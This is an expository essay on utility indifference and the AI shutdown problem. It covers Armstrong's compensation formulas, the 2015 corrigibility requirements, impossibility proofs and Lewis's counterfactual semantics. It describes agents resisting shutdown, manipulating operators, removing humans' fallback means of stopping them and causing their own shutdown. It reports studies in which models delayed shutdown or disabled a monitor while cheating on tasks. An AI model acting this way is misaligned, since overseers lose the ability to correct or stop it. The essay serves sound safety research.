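# Counterfactual semantics for utility indifference and related AI safety proposals

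## The shutdown button and the need for a counterfactual

Utility indifference is a proposal in AI safety for designing an artificial agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. If someone shuts the agent down, its score rises by roughly the amount it would have earned by continuing to run. Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed the idea. Several other safety proposals also reward or judge a system by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Each of these proposals therefore depends on a claim about events that never took place. Philosophers and computer scientists have several conflicting accounts of what such a claim means, and the choice of account changes what the agent has a reason to do.

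### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

The agents in this literature choose by expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome given that the agent takes the action:

$$E[U; a] = \sum_o p(o; a)\, U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up expected utility theory as the rule that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. A bet that pays 10 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected utility of 5, so an agent following this rule would trade the bet for a guaranteed 6. The theory allows utility to depend on anything, such as the number of paperclips, the number of cups of coffee delivered, or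 something much closer to what people care about.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, considers such an agent with an off switch and the goal of making paperclips. The agent would make fewer paperclips after a shutdown, so any action that lowers the chance of shutdown raises its expected utility, even if it has no drive to survive. The same reasoning applies to a great many other goals. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

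The incentive matters only if the agent can act on it. Thornley contrasts such an agent with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it, so people alone decide whether it shuts down. A more capable agent could disable the switch, copy itself to other servers, or persuade its operators not to press it. Adding a shutdown routine to the code doesn't guarantee shutdown, because an agent that can edit its own code has a reason to delete the routine if it lowers the agent's expected utility.

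Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual case for expecting agents to resist shutdown moves too quickly from single goals to whole agents. Staying switched on may help with one goal, but an agent can have many, and respect for human preferences could be among them and outweigh the rest. He concludes that we can't tell whether an agent will resist without assumptions about which goals it has and how much each one counts. That seems right about prediction, but it has less force against the design problem, since people want an off switch precisely for the case where they got the goals wrong. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks for seven models in use in 2026. No model complied in every scenario, and overall rates of refusal or delay ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% depending on the setting. Some models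 cited unfinished work.

### Five requirements

The standard formal statement of the problem comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They used "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and took the shutdown button as the smallest case worth studying. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which and acts a second time. The programmers have a utility function for normal operation, $U_N$, which may contain mistakes. They also have a function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single utility function $U$ that meets five requirements:

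1. If someone presses the button, $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to get anyone else to.
4. $U$ favours building subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises $U_N$.

The third requirement is that the agent have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues include it because an agent with a strong incentive to be off, and no access to its own button, might do harm so that people press it. Thornley keeps this requirement in a shorter version of the problem, in which the agent must shut down on command, neither prevent nor cause the command, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thorstad drops it, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its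 own shutdown. That exception is reasonable, but it doesn't justify an agent arranging its own shutdown because shutdown gives it more utility.

Soares and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of leaving $U_N$ as it is and subtracting a penalty for tampering with the button. The agent would still have an incentive to avoid shutdown, so it would gain by finding a way to influence the programmers that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They wanted an agent with no such incentive, but they did not find a utility function that meets all five requirements.

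*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later proved that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements across a class of decision problems in which the agent has, among other things, a shutdown action and an action that rewrites its own rewards. Because this result is about the whole class, it leaves room for partial solutions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents one such solution, a method for modifying a goal so that the first three requirements and the fifth hold, with an extension for the fourth.

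### Paying the agent what it would have got

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use $U_N$ if the button stays unpressed and $U_S$ if someone presses it, with some fixed reward for shutting down. Everything then hangs on the size of that reward. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 and that people press with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone. By spending effort that takes 1 off the value of its normal work, the agent can cut the probability of a press to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Its expected utilities are:

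| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With a reward of 0, the agent gives up utility to keep people away from the button, and with a reward of 20, it gives up utility to bring them to it. Only the reward in the middle row gives the wanted behaviour, because it makes a press and no press worth the same to the agent. Soares and colleagues proved that this problem is general. However much utility an action gives up, a low enough reward makes it worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a press, and a high enough reward makes it worthwhile if it raises that chance.

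Setting the reward at a fixed 10 would require the designers to know in advance how well the agent will do, and the right reward changes as the agent's prospects change. If an agent starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery, it has more to lose from shutdown than before, and the old reward is too small to make up for the loss. After a run of bad luck, the old reward is too large, and the agent gains by getting itself switched off.

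Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with one that adjusts when someone presses the button. The agent's utility then includes a compensation term, which adds the utility it would have got if no one had pressed the button and subtracts the utility it expects from the shutdown itself. The press therefore leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged, so it should have nothing to gain by making a press more or less likely.

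The idea depends on what the agent "would have got" if the button had stayed up. Once the button is down, nobody can observe that amount, so someone has to specify how to compute it.

### Counterfactuals and conditional probabilities

"If the button had stayed unpressed, the agent would have scored 10" is a counterfactual conditional, a statement of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". A is the antecedent and C the consequent. It is tempting to swap such a statement for a conditional probability, which is easier to calculate. The probability of C given A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A:

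$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } C)}{P(A)}$$

This measures how far A is a sign of C. It makes no difference to the calculation why the two go together.

A conditional probability and a counterfactual can give very different answers. Someone who sees the lights on in a house can infer that somebody is home, but, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning* points out, someone who switches the lights on cannot. Suppose that out of 100 evenings a family is home on 70, with the lights on for 63 of them, and away on 30, with the lights on for 3. The house is dark on 34 evenings, and the family is home on 7 of those, so the probability that they are home given that the house is dark is about 0.21. But if they are in fact home with the lights on, then on the ordinary reading of the counterfactual they would almost certainly still have been home if the lights had been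 off, because of a blown fuse, for example. The answers differ because the lights depend on whether the family is home, but the family's whereabouts don't depend on the lights.

Soares and colleagues defined their compensation term with conditional expectations. At the end of their paper, they suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might repair one of the term's faults, but they left the details to future work.

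In 1947, Nelson Goodman raised the basic difficulty of deciding which facts to keep fixed when we evaluate a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates it with a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only if we keep fixed that the match is dry and the room has oxygen. We can't keep every fact fixed, since one of them is that the match did not light. A rule that keeps only the facts that would still have held if I had struck the match is circular, because it uses one counterfactual to explain another. Rival accounts of counterfactuals differ largely in which facts they keep fixed.

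Those accounts often use possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could have gone, specified in every detail, and the actual world is one of them. The philosopher David Lewis evaluated a counterfactual by looking at the worlds where its antecedent is true and, among those, at the ones closest to ours.

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The graph for the house has an arrow from "family home" to "lights on" and no arrow back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as breaking the arrows that point into a variable, so that setting it by hand changes only the variables downstream of it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built his account of counterfactuals on this operation.

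### Two test cases

Abstract differences between accounts are easier to judge using a couple of small problems where the right behaviour is clear beforehand.

The coin case comes from Soares and colleagues. Someone is about to toss a fair coin. $U_N$ assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails, and the agent can't affect how the coin lands. The agent can either watch or build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin comes up tails. Nobody else will press the button. If the agent watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the agent is compensated with the utility it would have got if the button had stayed unpressed. How much utility is that?

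A fixed payment can give the agent a reason to build the arm. Suppose that a press always brings the agent's total to 5, which seems fair because it equals the value of watching. The arm then yields 10 on heads and 5 on tails, an average of 7.5, so the agent builds it. The compensation has to depend on the circumstances of the press, in this case the coin, and a reading of the counterfactual has to determine how.

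The failed-button case adapts an example from an Alignment Forum post, *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. The post gives no numbers, so those used here are illustrative. The agent's normal work is worth 10. With probability 0.4, people will try to press the shutdown button. The button works, but if people pressed it and it failed, they would stop the agent by other means (bombs, in the post), and its utility by $U_N$ would be 2 instead of 10. Beforehand, the agent can give up 1 unit of utility to ensure that people would not use those other means, for instance by manipulating them psychologically.

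In reality, that second action has no benefit. If people press the button, it works and they need no fallback, and if they don't press it, they never think of one. The action could only benefit the agent through the compensation term, which depends on an imagined course of events in which the button stays unpressed. There are at least two ways to imagine this. In the first, people never try to press the button, and the agent finishes its work undisturbed. In the second, they try to press it, nothing happens, and they go to fetch the bombs. The button stays unpressed in both cases, but the agent's utility is 10 in the first and 2 in the second.

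A good reading of the counterfactual should give the agent no reason to build the arm or take the second action. Building the arm violates the third requirement, since the agent would be causing its own shutdown to escape a bad result. The second action is easier to miss because it leaves the button alone, but it would remove people's only means of stopping the agent if the button actually fails.

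## Utility indifference with conditional probabilities

The earliest versions of the compensation term used ordinary conditional probability. Their designers took "if the button had stayed unpressed" to mean "given that the button stays unpressed", and averaged the agent's utility over those cases. This reading is convenient because an agent that can predict the results of its actions already has most of the numbers it needs.

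### Armstrong's rescaling

Armstrong's technical report *Utility indifference* (2010) starts with a guard who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign that it is turning against people. A capable system that meant to defect would first take control of the detonator, the explosives or the guard. If it did not care whether the explosives went off, it could skip that step, and its plan would be simpler and more likely to work. Armstrong wanted to produce this indifference without requiring anyone to understand the system's utility function $u$, which might be too complicated to follow.

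His method needs a random event $X$ with two possible results. Say that $X=1$ means the detonator's signal gets through and $X=0$ means it fails. Sort all possible worlds into groups, so that the worlds in a group $E$ share the same history up to $X$. Each group then splits into $E_1$, where the signal gets through, and $E_0$, where it fails. Write $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ for the average of $u$ over each part, weighted by probability. The new utility function $v$ equals $u$ everywhere except in $E_1$, where

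$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

The average of $v$ over $E_1$ is $U(E_1) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) = U(E_0)$, so before $X$ happens, the agent expects the same utility from either result. The amount of compensation depends on the agent's history. If a group averages 10 when the signal fails and 1 when it gets through, the formula adds 9 to every world in $E_1$. In a group whose history includes some bad luck, the averages might be 4 and 1, and the formula adds only 3.

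Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement for $X$, partly so that its probability would stay constant. He was also worried about division by zero. If the agent learned in advance that the signal could not fail, $U(E_0)$ would be an average over worlds with total probability zero, and the formula would be undefined. He conceded that people could not sort the possible worlds themselves, and that it would be risky to leave the sorting to an AI that was still revising its picture of the world. But a rough sorting does no harm, because an agent that can't yet tell two groups of worlds apart can apply the formula to both together and refine the sorting later.

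Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, adapted the idea to an agent whose goals people want to change. The agent acts purely on its old utility function before the change and purely on its new one afterwards, and it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

### Conditioning on the button

Soares and colleagues used a variation that has no separate random event and conditions on the button itself. Write $a_1$ for the first action, which the agent takes before people press the button or leave it alone. The agent's utility is $U_N$ if the button stays up and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if it goes down, where the compensation term is

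$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1]$$

Since $f$ depends only on the first action, it is constant by the time the agent acts again. After a press, the agent therefore shuts down, because shutting down scores highest under $U_S$.

To see what the agent does before the press, compare its expected utility in the two cases. If the button stays up, that is $E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1]$ by definition. If the button goes down, it is

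$$E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1] + f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1]$$

because the two $U_S$ terms cancel. The overall expected utility is a weighted average of two equal numbers, so the weights don't matter:

$$E[U; a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1]$$

The agent's expected utility no longer depends on the probability of a press. If normal operation has a utility of 10, and making a press more or less likely reduces utility by 1, the agent gets 10 for leaving the button alone and 9 for interfering.

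The equation also means that the agent chooses its first action as a $U_N$-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief". They compare an agent that is sure a coin will land tails with one that has no such belief but gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the second because its bet makes no difference to it if the coin lands heads. They define effective disbelief for events whose probability the agent cannot affect, but an agent can usually affect the probability that its shutdown button is pressed.

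### The two test cases

In the coin case, an agent that watches the toss never sees the button go down, so its value is the plain average of 10 and 0, which is 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads. Given an unpressed button, heads is therefore certain:

$$E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; \text{arm}] = 1 \times 10 + 0 \times 0 = 10$$

When the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent receives compensation of 10, because the coin lands heads in every world where the button stays up. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

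The good outcome can be as unlikely as you like. Suppose the agent buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Given that the button is not pressed, the ticket has won, so the agent values this plan as highly as a certain win, even though the plan almost always ends in shutdown.

Soares and colleagues point out that the agent can also have the opposite incentive. If an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, an unpressed button means tails, and the agent's value is 0. Removing the arm raises it to 5. People can have the same effect as either arm. An agent that expects its programmers to shut it down whenever it gets what $U_N$ counts as very good news has a reason to change the programmers. One that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it gets bad news,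 so that people press the button for it. The proof of indifference remains correct, but it covers only actions that change how likely a press is, not actions that change which circumstances a press is correlated with.

The agent behaves better in the failed-button case. Since the button works, it stays unpressed only if people never tried to press it. In those worlds nobody fetches the bombs, and the agent's normal work is worth 10. Giving up 1 to remove the fallback would leave 9 in the same worlds, so the agent doesn't do it. The result barely changes if the button fails once in a hundred presses. The probability that an unpressed button is a failed one is then about 0.007, and the agent's value without giving up 1 is still about 9.95.

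### Compensation through a random failure

Armstrong's original version gives different results in both cases. Suppose people press the button and a random event then determines whether the signal gets through, which it nearly always does. The compensation after a successful shutdown is calculated from worlds with the same history, including the press, in which the signal failed.

In the coin case, that shared history includes the coin. If the arm presses the button after tails, the agent would have had tails and a utility of 0 with or without the signal. The arm is worth 5, the same as watching, and the lottery device is equally useless as long as the agent can't influence the random event. In the failed-button case, however, people press with probability 0.4, and if the signal fails they fetch the bombs. The agent's value is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.8$ if it leaves this fallback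 in place and 9 if it gives up some utility to remove it, so it removes it. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* describes the general problem that the compensation depends on a strange world in which people have tried to change the agent, failed, and perhaps begun to panic.

The random event also makes the agent act as if the signal were certain to fail once people have pressed the button. Soares and colleagues mention that Armstrong's version still leads to bad gambles. Suppose that the agent has assets worth 10 and that the signal fails once in a million times. The agent makes sure its button is pressed and offers a businessperson a bet. The businessperson takes everything the agent owns if the signal gets through, and pays the agent 100 if it fails. The businessperson sees an almost certain profit. The agent's compensation is based on the worlds where the signal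 failed and it won the bet, so it values the deal at 110, against 10 for doing nothing. It then almost certainly loses everything. The deal also gives it a reason to cause its own shutdown.

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that, under one natural definition of indifference, no formula can give indifference without such bets. The proof uses two conditions on an agent with utility function $U$ that is supposed to be indifferent to some event. First, if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility. Second, if one action has higher expected utility both given that the event happens and given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action. An agent that breaks the second condition will sometimes accept lower expected utility in both cases to change the event's probability.

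In the example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent is meant to be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he visits. He is also a persuasive pacifist, so the country he visits will probably surrender.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
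|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The first condition makes the agent prefer the second row to the first and the fourth to the third. The second condition makes it prefer the third row to the second, since 0.0 is greater than −0.1 and 1.0 is greater than 0.9, and likewise the first row to the fourth. Its preferences are therefore circular. The same construction works for any utility function that isn't constant.

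The 2015 agent avoids the circle by violating the first condition. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if its button stays up and destroys a million if the button goes down, however likely a press is and even if the bet doesn't affect whether the button is pressed. This is a serious flaw, but the proof doesn't show that every solution must have it to the same degree. An agent could violate either condition in limited and harmless ways.

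A reader replied to the proof by questioning whether the first condition is desirable. An AI trying to raise human intelligence could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. Both plans make a button press very unlikely, and the virus scores higher on the AI's utility function, so the first condition favours the virus. The 2015 agent would also choose the virus, because it conditions on the button being unpressed regardless of why nobody pressed it.

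### Fixed weights and stable actions

Arbital discusses two proposals that keep the conditioning and change how the agent combines its two utility functions. The simpler one gives them fixed weights, for instance

$$0.75 \, E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] + 0.25 \, E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

The agent behaves as if the probability of a press were always 0.25, so it has no reason to try to change that probability. It also can't escape a disaster that matters under $U_N$ by moving into the case where $U_S$ applies, because $U_N$ keeps its weight of 0.75.

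The agent can still shift a disaster into the worlds where the button is pressed. Suppose that an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. Given that the button is unpressed, the asteroid misses, so the larger term now describes a safe world. By the agent's reckoning, the plan has cut the chance of a strike from 99% to 25%. Building the arm in the coin case works the same way, raising the first term from $0.75 \times 5$ to $0.75 \times 10$. A comment on *Double indifference is better indifference* gives another example, in which an agent has a one-in-ten chance of ending up with 10 units of resources. If it presses the button only when it has 10, then by its own accounting it has them half the time.

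Fixed weights are also wrong as probabilities, so Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor looked for weights that match the real probabilities. Under their rule, the agent must choose a stable action, meaning one that is best when the probability of a press is held fixed at the value that action produces. Arbital first considers this rule with ordinary conditioning, and the asteroid example shows that there may be no stable action. If the agent starts from a low probability of a press, it wants to press the button only if the asteroid strikes, because the strike then falls in the pressed case, which has little weight. But this makes the real probability of a press 99%. The unpressed case now has little weight, so the agent wants to press only if the asteroid misses. That lowers the real probability to 1%, and the agent switches back.

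This leaves out choosing at random. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, where Olah and Taylor's proposal first appeared, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a stable probability distribution over actions exists. In the post's example, an agent can shut down at once, press its own button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips (after which people press the button), or destroy the button and make 9. With the button up, its utility is the number of paperclips. With the button down, it gets 10 for having shut down at once, 5 for having pressed the button first, and nothing for the other two options. No single option is stable. The only stable mixture is to shut down at once half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. A press is then 50% likely, and these two options each have a value of 5.

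So a solution exists, but it isn't the desired behaviour, since half the time the agent shuts down when nobody has asked it to. With randomisation, the asteroid case also has a solution if a strike is equally bad under both utility functions. The agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button only after a strike or only after a miss. The probability of a press is then 0.5, and neither plan looks better than the other, but the asteroid still has a 99% chance of hitting. Olah and Taylor's full proposal uses Pearl's do-operator to set the button's state by intervention instead of conditioning on it.

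### Successors that ignore the button

Soares and colleagues proved that their agent fails the fourth requirement because it will not use any resources to make its successors obey shutdown commands. This failure has little to do with coins or news.

They imagine an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10, that making the machines stop on command reduces this by 0.1, and that $U_S$ assigns 5 to a shutdown in which the machines stop and −1,000 to one in which they keep running. If the agent includes the stop command, its compensation after a press is $9.9 - 5 = 4.9$, for a total of 9.9. If it doesn't, the compensation is $10 - (-1000) = 1010$, for a total of 10. The agent therefore leaves out the stop command to gain 0.1, because the subtraction meant to keep it from seeking shutdown also cancels the penalty for every harm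 that its shutdown will do.

Sources disagree about whether Armstrong's version has the same fault. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, wrote that it does not. Arbital attributes the fault to Armstrong's 2010 report and credits the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. The 2010 formula seems to support Arbital, because anything that lowers $U(E_1)$ raises the correction by the same amount. Armstrong was cautious about self-improving systems. He expected that an AI with a rescaled utility function would normally replace it only with another rescaled one, but he noted exceptions, such as a rival threatening to blow up any AI made indifferent in this way.

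*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found a related weakness in a simple version of utility indifference. In this version, shutting down gives the agent as much utility as it would otherwise expect at the point where people can press the shutdown button. This removes its reason to resist at that point, but not necessarily its reason to avoid reaching that point or to become an agent with no button.

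It's not obvious that a better counterfactual would help, since the harm cancels out however one computes the bonus. *Human Control* (2023) reports that a later method, causal indifference, gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building subagents that resist it. But the two faults seem to need separate solutions. Fixed weights already give the agent a reason to repair the machinery, even with ordinary conditioning, because they include $U_S$ in the sum without subtracting it. In the example, giving up 0.1 utility for the repair lowers the first term by $0.75 \times 0.1$ and raises the second by $0.25 \times 1005$. However, fixed weights don't remove the reason to build the arm.

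### Relatives of the idea since 2025

Recent work still uses compensation but changes the counterfactual the agent considers. The closest proposal is *Corrigibility Transformation*, which first lets the agent refuse any update to its goals, including shutdown, without penalty. It then rewards each action with the value the agent predicts for that action if it refuses all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Since the agent already receives the value it expects from refusing, it has no reason to refuse.

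This works in the coin case, because an agent that imagines ignoring the button gets 5 whether or not the arm exists, so any loss of utility from building the arm is enough to deter it. It works less well in the failed-button case. If people respond to a refusal by fetching the bombs, the agent values leaving the fallback in place at 6.8 and removing it at 9, just as with Armstrong's random event. The method assumes that refusing doesn't lower the agent's utility, but here it does. The method also protects only the update channels that the designers have named. In one of the paper's grid-world experiments, the agent is meant to disable a shutdown signal from any other channel.

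The paper's results with language models are encouraging within those limits. Three models attempted coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. When the prompt stated the plain goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases.

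Thornley instead proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he'd be better off not having paid his taxes. This reasoning ignores how not paying affects the chance of jail. A similar complaint applies to the 2015 agent, which ignores its effect on the chance of a button press, but the designers of the shutdown button wanted the agent to ignore that effect. The arm example shows a different fault, because there the agent treats a correlation it has created as if it were good luck.

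### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compared this fault to evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news if one learned one had performed it. David Lewis had criticised that theory in 1981 as "an irrational policy of managing the news". The comparison is inexact because the 2015 agent can predict the effects of its own actions causally. It goes wrong when it conditions on the button, because if an arm presses the button only on tails, an unpressed button is good news about the coin.

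This is why they thought counterfactual reasoning might help where conditioning had failed. After the coin has landed tails and the arm has pressed the button, one can ask what the coin would have shown if the button had stayed up. If the answer is still tails, the compensation is 0 and the agent gains nothing from the arm. The commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference* took the same view and knew of no remedy other than a causal counterfactual. Soares and colleagues were less hopeful about the machinery problem, which they considered central to how indifference balances the two utility functions.

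In a footnote about what an agent "would" choose, Armstrong (2015) wrote that an intuitive understanding of counterfactuals was enough for his purposes. It is not enough for the compensation term, because supposing that the coin stays on tails may also hold fixed people's decision to press the button, which brings back the bombs. Conditioning avoids this, so a counterfactual that replaces it has to hold the coin fixed but not the decision to press.

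## Lewis's closest possible worlds

Similarity semantics evaluates a counterfactual at the possible worlds most like ours in which the antecedent is true. Robert Stalnaker published a version of it in 1968, and David Lewis published another in 1973. This account gives the right answer in the coin case, because the closest worlds keep the coin as it landed. But in the failed-button case, the closest worlds also keep people's decision to press the button, so the agent gives up some utility to remove those people's fallback.

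### The truth condition

Under Stalnaker's simpler condition, "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if C is true in the closest world where A is true. This presupposes that exactly one such world is closest. Lewis (1973), in *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility*, objected that worlds can tie for closest. Suppose that the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. A world where both are French may be exactly as close to ours as a world where both are Italian, in which case no single world is closest.

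One remedy is to require that C be true in every closest world where A is true. On this rule it is false that the composers would both have been French, and false that they would both have been Italian, but true that they would have been one or the other. The rule still assumes that at least one world is closest, which Lewis also doubted. Among worlds where Lewis is over seven feet tall, one where he is 7.1 feet tall is closer to ours than one where he is 7.2 feet tall, one where he is 7.05 feet tall is closer still, and so on without end.

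His final condition therefore doesn't mention closest worlds at all. The counterfactual is true if either of these holds:

- A is true in no world that is near enough to consider, in which case the counterfactual is trivially true.
- Some world where A and C are both true is closer to ours than any world where A is true and C is false.

A defender of Stalnaker can deal with ties by calling a counterfactual true only if it is true whichever of the tied worlds is picked. "They would both have been French" then has no truth value, whereas for Lewis it is false. Neither answer helps much in calculating a compensation term, because if the agent scores 10 in one of the closest worlds and 2 in another, there is no single amount that it would have scored.

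The endless series of closer worlds matters less here, because the two test cases involve only a few possible courses of events. To keep his formulations simple, Lewis (1981) pretended in *Ordering Semantics* that there are only finitely many worlds. On that assumption, his condition amounts to C being true in all the closest worlds where A is true.

Adding to a counterfactual's antecedent can change whether the counterfactual is true, because the antecedent determines which worlds are closest. In Lewis's example, if one person had shirked their duty, no harm would have come of it, but if a second person had shirked as well, harm would have come. In *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Collins, Hall and Paul compare closeness between worlds to distance between towns. Even if the closest town with a bank has no hardware store, the closest town with both a bank and a restaurant may be further away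 and may have one.

The same thing happens with shutdown buttons. Suppose nobody wants to stop the agent today. Then "If the button had been broken, the agent would have finished its work" is true, but "If the button had been broken and people had tried to press it, the agent would have finished its work" is false, because they would have fetched the bombs. So it matters a good deal whether an antecedent mentions only the button or also what people were trying to do.

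### Nixon and the nuclear button

The truth condition doesn't specify which worlds are close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis at first relied on our familiar sense of overall similarity. In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine showed that this gives wrong answers. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, at least if the button was working. But suppose there never is a nuclear holocaust. A world where Nixon presses the button and a small fault stops the signal is then far more like ours than one where the holocaust happens. The similarity account therefore seems to make Fine's counterfactual false.

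Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that the similarity relevant to counterfactuals is not the kind we judge offhand. We should start from counterfactuals that we already know to be true or false and look for an ordering of worlds that yields those verdicts. Collins and colleagues describe this as reverse engineering the ordering. Lewis assumed, for the sake of argument, that our laws are deterministic, so that two worlds which obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike for any stretch of time. He then compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button:

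| World | What happens | Breaches of our laws | Exact match with our history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and war follows | One small | Until shortly before the press |
| 2 | Nothing breaches our laws, and the past has always differed in whatever way leads Nixon to press | None | Never |
| 3 | As in world 1, but a second small breach stops the signal | Two small | Until shortly before the press, with only a rough likeness afterwards |
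| 4 | As in world 1, but the signal stops and every trace of the press vanishes | One small, one large | At all times except around the press |

Fine's counterfactual is true only if world 1 is closer than the other three. Lewis obtained that result with a ranked list, in which each item outweighs the ones below it:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied breaches of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match exactly.
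3. Avoid small, local and simple breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about greatly.

World 4 ranks below world 1 on the first item, because erasing every trace takes a large breach. World 2 ranks below world 1 on the second, because it never matches our history exactly. World 3 has one more small breach than world 1, and its only advantage is a future roughly like ours, which comes last on the list. The absence of a war therefore makes a world almost no closer to ours.

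Lewis was unsure whether approximate similarity should count a little or not at all, since different examples seemed to support different answers. Schaffer (2004) still called Lewis's account the standard view of counterfactuals in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, which collects counterexamples to it.

### Small miracles

The extra neurons in Nixon's brain are what Lewis called a small miracle, an event that breaks the laws of our world but not those of the world in which it happens. Without the miracle, determinism would require every earlier moment to be different too, and we would know too little about that altered past to say what would have followed from it.

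The second item on the list favours a late miracle, because every extra hour of exact match with actual history brings a world closer. A world where Nixon has a different upbringing, and presses the button for that reason, loses decades of exact match for no gain. But the miracle can't happen at the last instant. If an unlit matchstick lies still, a foot from the box, until the moment someone strikes it, it has to cross that foot in no time. So Lewis allowed a short transition period before the antecedent, in which events depart smoothly from their actual course. He thought the transition might go in various ways, and he hoped there would be no detailed truths about which way it would have gone.

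Nothing on the list refers to past or future. An exact match with our future would count just as much as an exact match with our past, but it is much harder to get. When Nixon presses the button, he leaves fingerprints, a click on a tape recording, a slightly warmer wire, and light that escapes through the window into space. One small miracle can start the departure from actual history, but undoing all the effects of the button press would take a great many miracles of many different kinds. According to Lewis, this is why we normally treat the past as fixed when we suppose that the present is different. He accepted that in some conversations we backtrack, letting the causes of the antecedent change as well, but he set those readings aside as special cases.

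### Imaging

An agent needs an expected value to choose an action, and a truth condition doesn't provide one. Because the agent doesn't know which world is actual, it has to work out what would have happened in each one and average the results. In 1976 Lewis described an operation that does this, called imaging. Imaging on A moves each world's probability to the closest world where A is true. A world where A is already true keeps its probability, because every world is closer to itself than to any other.

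Write $\sigma(A, w)$ for the closest world to $w$ in which A is true. The expected utility after imaging is

$$E_A[U] = \sum_w P(w)\, U(\sigma(A, w))$$

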